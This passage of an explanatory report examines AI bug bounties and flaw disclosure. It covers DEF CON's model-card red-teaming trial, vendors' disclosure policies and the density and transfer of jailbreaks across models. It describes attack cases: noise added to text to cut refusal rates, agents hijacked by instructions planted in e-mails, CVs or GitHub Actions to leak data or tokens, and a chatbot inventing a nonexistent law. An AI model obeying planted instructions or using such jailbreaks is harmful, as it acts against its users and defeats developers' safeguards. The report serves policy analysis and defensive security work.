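- **Evidence:** did the participant build the dataset soundly, and do the statistics support the claim?

The organisers compared the rubric to a crude CVSS score. The ideal report gave adequate evidence of a violation in an area that published tests had not covered. Participants could also challenge a published result, but the judges would look more closely at their data. This favoured people who looked for gaps in the card over those who tried to overturn its numbers.

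Many participants were used to security bounties and started by submitting single prompts that had produced a harmful answer. The panel rejected most reports at the first stage, most commonly because they showed a known kind of failure without evidence that it was systematic. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that after half a day of judging, the organisers raised the main bounty tenfold, to $500, for evidence that required a change to the model card. They also added a $50 bounty for a single prompt that violated the card.

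The judges then went back over all the earlier reports and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. At the end of the first day they stopped accepting single jailbreaks for the $50 bounty, but a systematic jailbreak could still earn $500. The organisers explained that if a system behaves properly 99% of the time, a person needs only 100 guesses on average to find a failure. McGregor and colleagues add that participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each. As at curl, reports had become much easier to produce than to check.

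McGregor and colleagues still think the small bounty was worth having. They describe a security engineer who was frustrated when the panel rejected his single prompts, and again when it stopped paying for single jailbreaks. He kept going and learned to make a systematic case. He earned $2,350 in total, including two $500 bounties and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. They doubt he would have continued without the early $50 payments.

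Farley gives the engineer's own account in *Generative Red Team 2 Review*. The reviewers of an early report asked him to quote the part of the model card he was disputing and to compare the failure rate it reported with the rate he had observed. He had to ask what a model card was. That night he ran 20 prompts 25 times each and submitted the results at three in the morning, but the reviewers wanted more data.

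Those 500 runs were weaker evidence than they might seem, because running one prompt 25 times gives a good estimate of how often that prompt works but little information about whether the method works with other requests. Farley concluded that a solid case needed at least 100 different prompts. He eventually showed that adding a type of noise to the text reduced the model's refusal rate for malicious requests from a nominal 90% to between 66% and 72%, and the organisers added those figures to the card. Another of his reports failed because he ran out of time to count the results.

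The event's software recorded every prompt and output, so judges could see the attempts that a participant left out of a report. Those attempts can make a large difference to how strong the evidence is. Suppose a participant tests 20 unrelated topics on which the model performs exactly as the card says, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a violation by accident. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. A report covering only the topic with the false alarm might look convincing, but a judge with the full log would see the other 19 tests. McGregor and colleagues write that spot checks exposed several submissions whose arguments did not match their data.

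Even a complete log covers only what people do on the platform. OLMo is freely available, so a participant could have searched for weaknesses on another computer and then entered only the prompts that worked. The judges could rerun those prompts to rule out a lucky result, but they would not know how many other prompts the participant had tried.

### The legal advice report

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a policy researcher at CSET, won the prize for the best single report. In *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he writes that he first earned a bounty for a jailbreak, then was confused by the organisers' distinction between vulnerabilities and flaws. After talking to an organiser, he realised that he should attack the model card instead of the model. The card did not mention legal advice, so he set out to show that using OLMo for legal advice would be dangerous.

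He asked the model for help with laws that did not exist, such as an "AI Sanitation Bill" in Nevada. The model summarised the bill and gave it a number. Any summary of a nonexistent law had to be invented, so he no longer needed to check each answer against real law. He submitted eight prompts with statistics on how often each one worked. The judges asked for 20 different prompts in total, so he wrote 12 more.

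The organisers then added a warning to the model card that the model might accidentally give professional advice and was no substitute for a qualified professional. McGregor and colleagues report that other documentation for the model, which participants had not seen, already ruled out legal advice. The report therefore counted as a finding against the event's model card, but might not have counted as one against the model's full documentation. A disclosure programme would need to settle which documents count before anyone submits a report.

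The warning also didn't change the model's behaviour. McGregor and colleagues believe it will make responsible users much less likely to repeat two earlier incidents, in which lawyers submitted AI-invented cases to courts. They don't offer evidence that such users read model cards, and a lawyer who doesn't check whether a case exists may not read the model card either. Most security bounty researchers would be disappointed if a company paid for a vulnerability and then only added a warning to the manual.

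The case also raises the question of how to treat uses that a card doesn't mention. McGregor and colleagues call the event's approach "denylisting", meaning that the vendor allows every use until somebody shows it is unsafe. Under "allowlisting", the vendor names the uses it supports and treats everything else as unsupported. With an allowlist, the vendor would have told users from the start not to rely on OLMo for legal advice, but a vendor could also avoid almost all reports by keeping the list very short. McGregor and colleagues suggest that combining the two approaches is probably best.

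### Would the proposed remedies work?

The extended model card worked as intended at DEF CON. Participants and judges had a text to argue about, and successful reports made it more accurate. But a company selling a product has little reason to publish ambitious claims and then pay people to disprove them, since vague or modest claims would be safer.

Cattell and colleagues' rule about common uses would stop a company from disowning its product's main uses. A use might count as common once it reaches a certain share of users, but the company usually holds those figures, so someone else would need access to them.

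The trial also showed that a card has to describe the whole system. While processing reports, the organisers discovered that they had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than they had expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, which did not guarantee a refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and many reports reflected it directly or indirectly. Participants could not see how the two were connected, so they could have measured a failure rate accurately without knowing whether the model or its filter was responsible.

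The case for an independent panel is strong in principle, but DEF CON only partly tested the idea. The model's developer and its safety partner made the first decisions, volunteers helped participants, and the organisers heard appeals. Cattell was an author of the original proposal and an organiser of the event, and the main account of the trial comes from people who helped run it. This doesn't make the account unreliable, but a company with a product to protect might have contested the same reports much more strongly.

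A panel would also need a lot of time and expertise. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. Whether an answer was harmful could depend on the user's intentions or on local law and culture. The judges consulted legal experts and had to work out whether a chemical formula was dangerous. They struggled to grade responses in languages such as Japanese and Korean, so they made English compulsory on the second day, and the event could no longer accept evidence of failures in other languages. Cattell and colleagues expect the panel's workload to be light because vendors and reporters will settle most cases themselves. That may be optimistic, given how long curl's certificate dispute lasted.

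Automated verification is the most practical of the three remedies, because software can easily run a prompt hundreds of times and keep the results. Scoring the results is harder. McGregor and colleagues say the automated scoring tools at DEF CON were more confusing than useful, and they thought the most valuable addition would be a way for participants to label outputs by hand. Verification also depends on the vendor keeping the tested version available. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of a commercial model often can't tell which version they are using, and a failure may be impossible to reproduce after an update.

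Since 2024, forms have progressed more than panels. In July 2025, Majumdar and colleagues were still recommending standard templates for flaw reports. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told the researchers they needed to know the model's version and whether the reporter had reached it through a website, another company's product or a direct connection. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

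Longpre and colleagues' reporting form, FLARE-AI, has six required fields and a longer optional path. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the designers fixed several sources of confusion. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster triage. A better form would give adjudicators enough information to repeat a test, but they would still have to decide how many failures are too many.

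Companies can avoid part of that decision by defining success narrowly in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten fixed questions about biological and chemical dangers. If a prompt had a 50% chance of working on each question independently, it would succeed on all ten in one pass only about once in 1,000 attempts. One complete success is therefore much better evidence of a systematic failure than one bad answer, as long as the hunter can't keep retrying each question until the prompt works.

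## Which AI failures do companies accept as bugs?

AI companies set out which failures they accept in a bounty's published scope, before anyone sees the evidence. OpenAI, for example, invited jailbreaks in its GPT-5 biology bounty but doesn't accept them in its public bounties. Most companies favour failures that a security team would recognise anyway, such as leaks of customer data. A researcher who can prove that a chatbot regularly gives false answers may therefore have no bounty to report it to.

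### A survey of 264 AI vendors

The broadest evidence comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study by Piao, Li and Woods at the University of Edinburgh. They released it in September 2025 as *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and revised it under its current title in January 2026. They took AI products listed by Gartner, a market research firm, and grouped them by company, which gave 264 vendors. The sample includes companies that train their own models and companies that sell AI applications or data analysis software, but not companies that only put a chatbot on their website.

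The researchers searched security.txt files, bounty platforms and the web for a way to report a vulnerability to each vendor. They found none for 96 vendors, or 36%, though two of these may have gone out of business. Bounties were run by 40%, 16% had a disclosure programme without payment, and the rest gave little more than a contact address. Of the companies that provide models, 8% lacked a reporting channel, compared with 68% of those selling data science platforms.

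The researchers then searched the 168 collected policies for AI terms. They found that 48 vendors, or 18% of the sample, mentioned AI risks, and divided the relevant text into 422 passages. Two researchers independently labelled 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance). One researcher then labelled the rest, so most of the labels depend on one person's judgement.

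A vendor whose rules don't mention AI may still accept AI reports. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had no rules about AI vulnerabilities, but it fixed one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Another 49 vendors had no AI rules of their own but used platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which have added AI categories to their report forms. A researcher can send these vendors an AI report but can't know beforehand whether they will accept it. Only seven vendors explicitly refused all AI reports, and one of them, Nubank, described its refusal as temporary.

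### What the policies include and exclude

Piao and colleagues counted how often vendors placed each kind of AI failure in or out of scope. The table shows eight of the 18 kinds.

| Kind of failure | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 |
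| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented answers) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are too small to support precise percentages. If one more vendor accepted hallucinations instead of excluding them, the acceptance rate would double from 14% to 29%. The paper also gives two different percentages for hallucination (17% and 14%) and for harmful output (45% and 42%). The order of the rows is more reliable than the differences between their percentages.

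Vendors most often accept a failure when they describe it by its effect on security. Across all 18 kinds, they accepted 29 of the 32 failures described this way, compared with 40 of the 58 described as attacks on a model, such as prompt injection or jailbreaking, and 25 of the 50 that concerned what a product generates. These categories overlap. A prompt injection that exposes another customer's files is also unauthorised access to data, so a vendor that generally excludes prompt injection might still pay for that report.

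Vendors most often excluded a failure because it had no demonstrable impact, a reason eight of them gave. Asana, for example, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact". Seven vendors said the model was behaving as expected, and five said such failures were hard to reproduce. Four, including GitHub, considered the risk low. Only two, including OpenAI, said they couldn't patch the problem. By these counts, vendors doubt that AI flaws matter to security more often than they doubt that the flaws can be fixed. Many policies give no reason, though, so other vendors may also have doubts about fixing them.

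Companies sometimes accept failures that their rules exclude. Nine companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encouraged AI reports, and five of the nine made exceptions to their exclusions for demonstrable harm. Priceline, a travel company, reviews AI reports case by case and pays if somebody can exploit the problem "in a meaningful way". Case-by-case review lets Priceline accept a serious failure that its rules didn't anticipate, but a researcher has to do the work before finding out what the company considers meaningful.

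Once vendors accept an AI vulnerability, they usually pay about as much for it as for a conventional one. One study found 33 bounties with public prices for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty paid the same as for conventional vulnerabilities, nine generally paid more and four paid less. None offered more for an AI vulnerability than for the most severe conventional one.

### How the policies compare with recorded incidents

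Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports from journalists, users and researchers. They linked 320 incidents, dating up to the end of 2024, to 47 of the vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents and misinformation for 15%, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports about content problems like these.

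The 5% figure makes vendors look more hostile to such reports than they are, because it counts vendors that have no reporting channel or never mention AI. Nearly half of the policies that mention harmful output accept reports of it. The database is also a poor sample of what goes wrong. It relies heavily on news coverage, and the press is more likely to cover a chatbot that insults somebody than a data leak that the company fixes quietly. Model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) made up less than 10% of the incidents, but that share may be too low because model theft can go unnoticed.

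The database also doesn't show which company's products fail most often. OpenAI accounted for 26% of the mentions in misinformation incidents, while its bounty excluded hallucinations. But ChatGPT has an enormous number of users, so more of its mistakes are likely to reach a journalist. Despite these problems, the comparison shows that a hunter who follows the vendors' rules has little reason to look for the failures that the public hears about most.

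The researchers recommend that vendors at least track toxic or false answers through dedicated reporting channels and monitoring, and share data so that outsiders can study the harm. They don't conclude that vendors should pay for reports of such answers.

Vendors have been slow to update their rules for some AI attacks. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor listed such attacks as in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Companies have since changed their AI rules more often. At least twenty did so in 2024 and more than fifteen in the first eight months of 2025, so any survey of scopes will go out of date quickly.

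### OpenAI's two bounties

At the time of the survey, OpenAI asked people to report problems with a model's behaviour through a separate form and did not pay for these reports. In March 2026 it opened a Safety Bug Bounty to complement its existing Security Bug Bounty.

A version of OpenAI's security rules from before March 2025 excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations, and getting the model to say bad things or write malicious code. The exclusions are in a section headed "STOP. READ THIS. DO NOT SKIM OVER IT", which suggests that many people had sent in jailbreaks anyway. OpenAI says that model safety problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. It makes an exception when a model's output also affects security in a way that staff can verify directly on a service within scope.

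OpenAI's (2025) policy for assigning CVE identifiers similarly excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour or content. But it also generally excludes vulnerabilities on OpenAI's own servers, so even a serious conventional fault in ChatGPT might not receive an identifier. A missing identifier is therefore little evidence of how seriously OpenAI takes a problem.

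Under the new bounty, OpenAI accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent at least half the time, and other harmful actions by its agents if the harm is plausible and material. It also pays for ways to extract proprietary information about a model's reasoning, evade an account ban or get around its controls on automated use. Much of this protects OpenAI's own property and platform, so the programme is less focused on harm to users than the word "safety" might suggest.

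General jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI's example is a jailbreak that makes a model use rude language or return information that is easy to find with a search engine. The reason for excluding these doesn't apply to jailbreaks that produce dangerous instructions, and OpenAI pays for some of those through private programmes, including $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards (OpenAI, 2026).

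A flaw outside the listed categories may still earn a reward if it creates a direct path to user harm and OpenAI can take "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition repeats the objection in the older security rules. A researcher might show that a chatbot's false answers endanger people and still not qualify, because no discrete fix would stop those answers.

The two programmes also have very different maximum payments. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reported a maximum of $7,500 for the safety programme at its launch, compared with $100,000 for the security programme. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) had announced the increase in the security maximum from $20,000 to $100,000. Average payments were much smaller. The safety programme rewarded two findings in its first few days, at an average of $500, while the security programme's average over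 the previous three months was $590.95.

In November 2026, OpenAI raised its security rewards again. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that rewards for findings of medium severity or higher rose on average to more than four times their previous level, measured at the middle of each range. OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 before bonuses for a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. According to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, OpenAI's example payment for a flaw that lets an attacker take over an account with one click rose from $6,500 to $51,577.

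The largest possible payment depends on three bonuses that multiply together. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives multipliers of 1.30 for a recently launched feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report with a reliable proof of concept. Applied to $100,000, these give $149,500, and a 15% loyalty bonus brings the total to $171,925. All three bonuses apply to the security programme, so skilled hunters have a strong financial reason to look for stolen passwords before they look for dangerous answers from a model.

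### Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

In the rules that Piao and colleagues examined in 2025, Google said it rejected jailbreaks because they affect only the session of the user who performs them and because preventing them completely may be infeasible. The first reason is convincing when a user tricks a chatbot into swearing at him, since nobody else is affected, but weak when the chatbot explains how to make a weapon, because the likely victims aren't using the product.

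*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar criticism. It says Google's AI bug bounty programme does not pay for jailbreaks that produce forbidden content, and argues that Google should probably make an exception for dangerous information. The programme also excludes hallucinations, but covers the theft of sensitive information and attacks that make an AI service unavailable to other users. Google pays more for a finding in Search than for the same kind of finding in NotebookLM, a research and note-taking tool.

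Google accepts some reports of problems outside ordinary security. Its Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program covers ways to misuse its products, on the grounds that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features". Model theft is clearly in scope because a model's design and weights (the numbers it learns in training) are valuable intellectual property.

Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for vulnerabilities in AI systems. One entry covers inputs that make a model produce a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". Read strictly, this entry, like OpenAI's 50% rule, excludes inputs that only occasionally cause a strange answer. Microsoft made more AI-related changes to its policy than any other vendor in the survey, mostly to its reward amounts and criteria. Quinn reports that Microsoft and Google have also extended their programmes to third-party open-source code that affects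 their cloud services.

Anthropic's policy has the most welcoming wording of the four, and the company says it actively seeks reports about the safety of its Claude models. Its larger rewards have been for narrower findings, such as the verified universal jailbreaks for which, according to Quinn, it paid up to $25,000 in a 2025 bounty. Getting Claude to give one forbidden answer would not have qualified for that bounty.

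### A hijacked agent and a false answer

An e-mail assistant that obeys instructions planted in incoming messages might forward the user's latest bank statement to an outside address because a stranger's message told it to. A security team would see an attacker using the assistant's permissions to steal confidential data, while a safety team would see an AI system acting against the person it is supposed to help. Both teams would be describing the same flaw, and the same report would give them what they need.

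They could also work on the same repair. The company could train the model to ignore instructions inside messages, which an AI developer would think of first. It could also add an ordinary software control that requires the user's approval before the assistant sends attachments to a new address. The approval step would help even when the training failed.

Companies do pay for this kind of finding, though sometimes very little. According to an account carried by ThreatCluster, researchers hijacked three AI agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub. The agents work with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on software projects, and the attacks could steal keys and access tokens, which let a program use a service as if it were the owner. All three companies paid bounties. Anthropic paid $100 for a vulnerability it rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity. According to the account,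 vendors often call such weaknesses expected behaviour and publish new security advice without fixing the underlying problem.

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells someone that two medicines are safe to take together. The mistake could do more damage than a leaked bank statement, but there is no attacker, nobody has seen private data, and the chatbot hasn't exceeded its permissions. A security analyst would therefore have nothing to analyse with the usual methods. Amazon takes roughly this position in its policy, which describes such problems as matters of responsible AI use with no clear effect on application security.

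The company could block that one question, but a user who worded it differently might still get the wrong answer. To find out how widespread the error is, the company would have to test many drug combinations, and it isn't obvious how much a bounty meant for single, repairable defects should pay for a report that prompts such work.

The false answer would be closer to a security problem if a stranger had planted an instruction on a web page that made the chatbot tell everyone who asked that the two medicines are safe. The answer would be the same, but somebody would have attacked other users through a route that the developer may be able to close. If the page only contained a false statement and the chatbot repeated it, the case would be harder to classify, because the chatbot would have relied on a bad source, as a person might, without following anyone's instruction.

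### Are AI flaws ordinary software flaws?

Some people think companies should handle AI flaws through existing software testing and disclosure systems. CISA argued in 2024 that AI red-teaming belongs within established software testing and evaluation. Piao and colleagues argue for disclosure on the grounds that a vendor should pay to fix a flaw that leaks user data, whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. On this view, AI differs from other software mainly in that people expect companies to prevent more kinds of harm. For example, nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the grammar in an abusive letter.

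Vendors readily accept failures defined by their security effects, which supports this view. Piao and colleagues also point out that 82% of vendors have no AI-specific disclosure rules, but this is much weaker support. The 82% includes the 36% with no reporting channel at all, who can hardly have decided that their existing policy covers AI. Only about 45% of the sample had a channel but did not mention AI, and some of those vendors may not have thought about it.

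Critics can object that vulnerability disclosure leaves no place for the false answer about medicines, and supporters can reply that it was never meant to handle every software failure. If a payroll program miscalculates somebody's tax, there is no attacker either, and its maker treats the complaint as an ordinary bug. The example shows that wrong outputs are not unique to AI. But the payroll company can look up the tax rules and correct the calculation, while a chatbot's developer may have neither a complete list of right answers nor a line of code to change.

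An engineer can often repair a conventional vulnerability by rewriting the code, but to repair a model, its developers may need to collect new data and check that the repair hasn't damaged something else. Companies that set up separate channels for AI flaws have this difference in mind. They can use these channels to ask for the right evidence from the start, such as how often a failure occurs. They can also rate AI flaws on a separate severity scale, as four of the nine companies that actively encouraged AI reports did.

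Separate channels can also make it easier for companies to ignore people who report problems. In the survey, eight vendors directed AI problems to an e-mail address, a form or a similar route and offered no reward. Piao and colleagues don't know which departments read the reports. A researcher who finds a hijacked agent may also struggle to decide whether it is a safety problem or a security one. But specialists can handle a report without the reporter having to choose the right team. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports between their programmes, so a report sent to the wrong one can still reach people who understand it. Companies can also pay for reports that arrive through a separate channel.

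Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argues that safety engineering is a better model for AI than security testing. Safety engineering is used for systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants, which can have accidents without an attacker. Engineers start with the system's purpose and the harm it could cause, then work backwards to how that harm might happen. They decide how much risk is acceptable and add protections before anyone uses the system.

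The medical chatbot could lead a patient to take a dangerous combination of drugs by inventing an answer, relying on old information or failing to ask about a third medicine. To prevent this, its developers could make it consult a maintained drug database, refuse when the database has no entry, and send difficult cases to a pharmacist. They would then test whether the whole system kept dangerous answers below an agreed rate. This deals with false answers much better than a bounty does, because nobody has to wait for an outsider to find them or argue about whether they count as attacks.

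Critics can object that a general-purpose chatbot has too many uses to analyse. A safety engineer could reply that the developer should then name the uses it has analysed and stop presenting the chatbot as suitable for the rest. This would be hard for companies that sell one model for nearly everything, and users may ignore the limits, but it is the same approach as the "allowlisting" that McGregor and colleagues considered for model cards.

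This approach works less well against attackers. A careful team may consider thousands of accidents and still miss an instruction hidden in an e-mail, because an attacker designed it to get around the protections the team had thought of. Bounty hunters are good at finding such attacks, and their reports could show engineers which dangers they had overlooked. The DEF CON report on legal advice similarly identified a risky use that the model card hadn't mentioned, though it didn't involve an attack.

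## Do bounties help when a flaw cannot be fully fixed?

OpenAI's public safety bounty requires a discrete fix because its goal is "to reward for bug fixes", as the company explains in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. Software bounties rest on the same idea, since each repair closes off one way in for attackers. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic also pay people to break safeguards that will probably never be unbreakable. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that no defence is perfectly robust.

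### Patching code and repairing a model

The firm with the invoicing program could close its SQL injection hole for good with a parameterised query, which makes the database treat whatever a user types as plain text. A programmer can test the patch by repeating the researcher's search. Rewording the attack won't get past the patch, because the protection doesn't depend on what the user types.

In both SQL injection and prompt injection, an attacker supplies text and the system treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that this resemblance is dangerous because prompt injection may never have the same kind of fix. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published the article in December 2025. One of his examples is a recruitment tool that uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate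 might hide an instruction in his CV, and the model might follow it.

A database handles commands and data differently, so programmers can keep them apart. A language model receives both as one stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the same way, whether the text came from the developer or the candidate. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection can be.

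Developers can still make prompt injection less likely to work. They can mark outside text as data, look for attempted injections, or train a model to prioritize its developer's instructions. David C is wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also warns buyers about any product whose seller claims it can stop prompt injection.

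His main advice is to limit what a hijacked model can do. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so conventional software has to restrict their actions. One rule, which he takes from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. The recruitment tool could then score a CV but not open other candidates' files. A candidate might still get an inflated score, and if the employer can't tolerate that, a language model may be unsuitable.

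A bounty can work well for this sort of finding. If a researcher shows that an injected instruction made the tool open other candidates' files, the employer learns which permission to remove. Removing it also protects those files against differently worded instructions that nobody has tried yet.

Dangerous instructions are harder to fix. When a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, an attacker wants the answer itself, so there is no permission to remove. The developer has to retrain the model, add or adjust a filter, or stop offering the model for some subjects. Retraining and filtering can both miss reworded requests and block harmless ones.

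Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers, which are filters that block forbidden requests and answers. Anthropic wrote a list of allowed and forbidden content, had its Claude model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. An early prototype blocked too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic tested an improved version with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The share that worked fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary requests by about 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and made the model 23.7% more expensive to run.

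Attackers can keep trying, so even at a 4.4% success rate, a persistent one would probably get an answer before long. One answer would still fall well short of a universal jailbreak, which has to work across a whole class of forbidden requests.

Anthropic's testers later found two new kinds of attack that got past the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a filter that checks each answer together with its request, whereas the old system had checked them separately. Because they changed the filter's input, the repair covered more than the specific prompts testers had submitted. After further work, their final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or about 500 interruptions per million exchanges, compared with about 3,800 at the earlier rate. It also cost less than a fortieth as much to run as their first version of the new filter.

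People disagree about how quickly developers can make such repairs. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers, so he has seen some of this work first-hand. But even if developers can block each class quickly, Google could be right about the problem as a whole, since blocking one class leaves the others open.

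Developers also need to test these repairs more broadly than a software patch. Repeating the reported jailbreak shows only whether the same words still work, so developers should try new wordings too. They should also include a large sample of harmless requests, because a filter that blocked everything would pass a test made up only of attacks.

### Are jailbreaks sparse or dense?

The value of a single repair depends partly on how many other ways in remain. Dan Geer, a security specialist, discussed this in his Black Hat conference speech *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (2014). Geer (2014) reproduces the passage in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet* and credits the security writer Bruce Schneier with asking whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one of six vulnerabilities in a program removes a sixth of the ways in, but fixing one of six thousand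 makes no detectable difference, and whoever paid to find it has wasted their money.

Geer believed that software vulnerabilities were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all. He suggested that the government offer ten times any competing bid and publish everything it bought. The high prices would attract more people to look for flaws, and publication would make other countries' secret stockpiles worthless. He was less sure about very large web applications that only a machine could have written, because a machine would have written their vulnerabilities too.

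His calculations treat all vulnerabilities as equally easy to find. Under that assumption, if an attacker searches at random until she finds one, fixing one of six increases her average search time by 20%, while fixing one of six thousand increases it by about 0.02%. But suppose one jailbreak takes an hour to find on average, while finding the first of the others takes ten hours. An attacker looking for any jailbreak will need about 55 minutes on average. If the developer blocks the easy one, she will need ten hours, even if thousands remain. Repairs can therefore be worthwhile when jailbreaks are dense, as long as the developer removes the easiest ones.

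How much bounties help also depends on whether bounty hunters and attackers find the same weaknesses. A reader called Paul made this point in a comment on *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (Schneier, 2015). Fixing vulnerabilities could help even when there are a great many, provided attackers and defenders look in the same places, but otherwise fixing a large share of even a small number might not stop any attacks. With jailbreaks, some overlap is likely because attackers and hunters can both start from publicly known techniques.

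Recent evidence suggests that jailbreaks are dense. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. According to Computer Weekly, AISI also found that protection varied greatly between systems.

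However, the easiest jailbreaks seem to be disappearing from some models. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of AISI's red team, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), which covers an AISI report from that December, gives a matching increase of roughly 40-fold. In 2026, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies' team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT.

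Progress has been uneven. Davies gives a time of five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. He also found models with openly available weights 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. He attributes the improvements to developers' work on safeguards. Hours are difficult to compare across years because attackers' methods also improve. If AISI's testers have become more skilled, the rise in hours understates how much stronger the safeguards are.

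Nobody has a good count of jailbreaks, partly because it isn't clear what to count. The largest set of examples comes from a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers from Gray Swan, AISI and other institutions, reports that almost 2,000 participants attacked AI agents built on 22 models. Participants tried to make the agents break their rules in 44 simulated tasks, such as handling medical records or shopping for a customer. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour.

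Those 62,000 successes include clusters of nearly identical attacks that worked on several tasks and models with small changes, so they represent fewer than 62,000 separate weaknesses. One such attack produced violations in 58% of the forbidden behaviours tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% of those tested on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. If a developer could block everything based on that template, many successful attacks would stop working at once. Jailbreaks might therefore be much sparser when counted by cause than by wording. David C's argument suggests a less encouraging conclusion about prompt injection. If all the attacks work because models don't separate instructions from data, they share a single cause that developers can't remove.

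### Do jailbreaks transfer between models?

An attack on one company's model can also work on a rival's. The Gray Swan competition's researchers took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on the others. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models tended to work well on other models, and the least robust models were vulnerable to attacks designed for almost any other model. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

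The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. A single attempt made the models break their rules for 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, and ten attempts raised the figure to close to 100% for most models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini were also vulnerable, although neither had been in the competition.

These rates measure what an attacker can do with a collection of attacks that have already worked, not how often a new attack works. In the competition, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The researchers prefer to count sessions, which could each include many attempts, and 12.7% of sessions ended in a violation. That rate was 5.7% when participants typed their attacks directly to the agent and 27.1% when they placed them in outside material for the agent to read.

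A jailbreak that transfers between models is more valuable to both attackers and defenders. An attacker can reuse it against several products, and a bounty hunter's report to one developer could help the others. In ordinary software, several products often share a vulnerability because they contain the same faulty library, and fixing the library once can fix them all. Two companies' AI models can share a weakness even if the companies share no code or training data. Each company then has to develop its own fix, and a filter that works for one model may not suit another.

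The transfer results come from models that companies were offering or preparing to release in spring 2025. Developers have since made their models considerably harder to attack, so the same experiment might give lower rates today. The finding about robust models would be worrying if it still holds, because the attacks that still work against stronger safeguards would be the ones that transfer most easily to other models.

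### What happened when companies paid people to break safeguards

Before releasing its classifiers, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of the prototype. Participants had to find a single method that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

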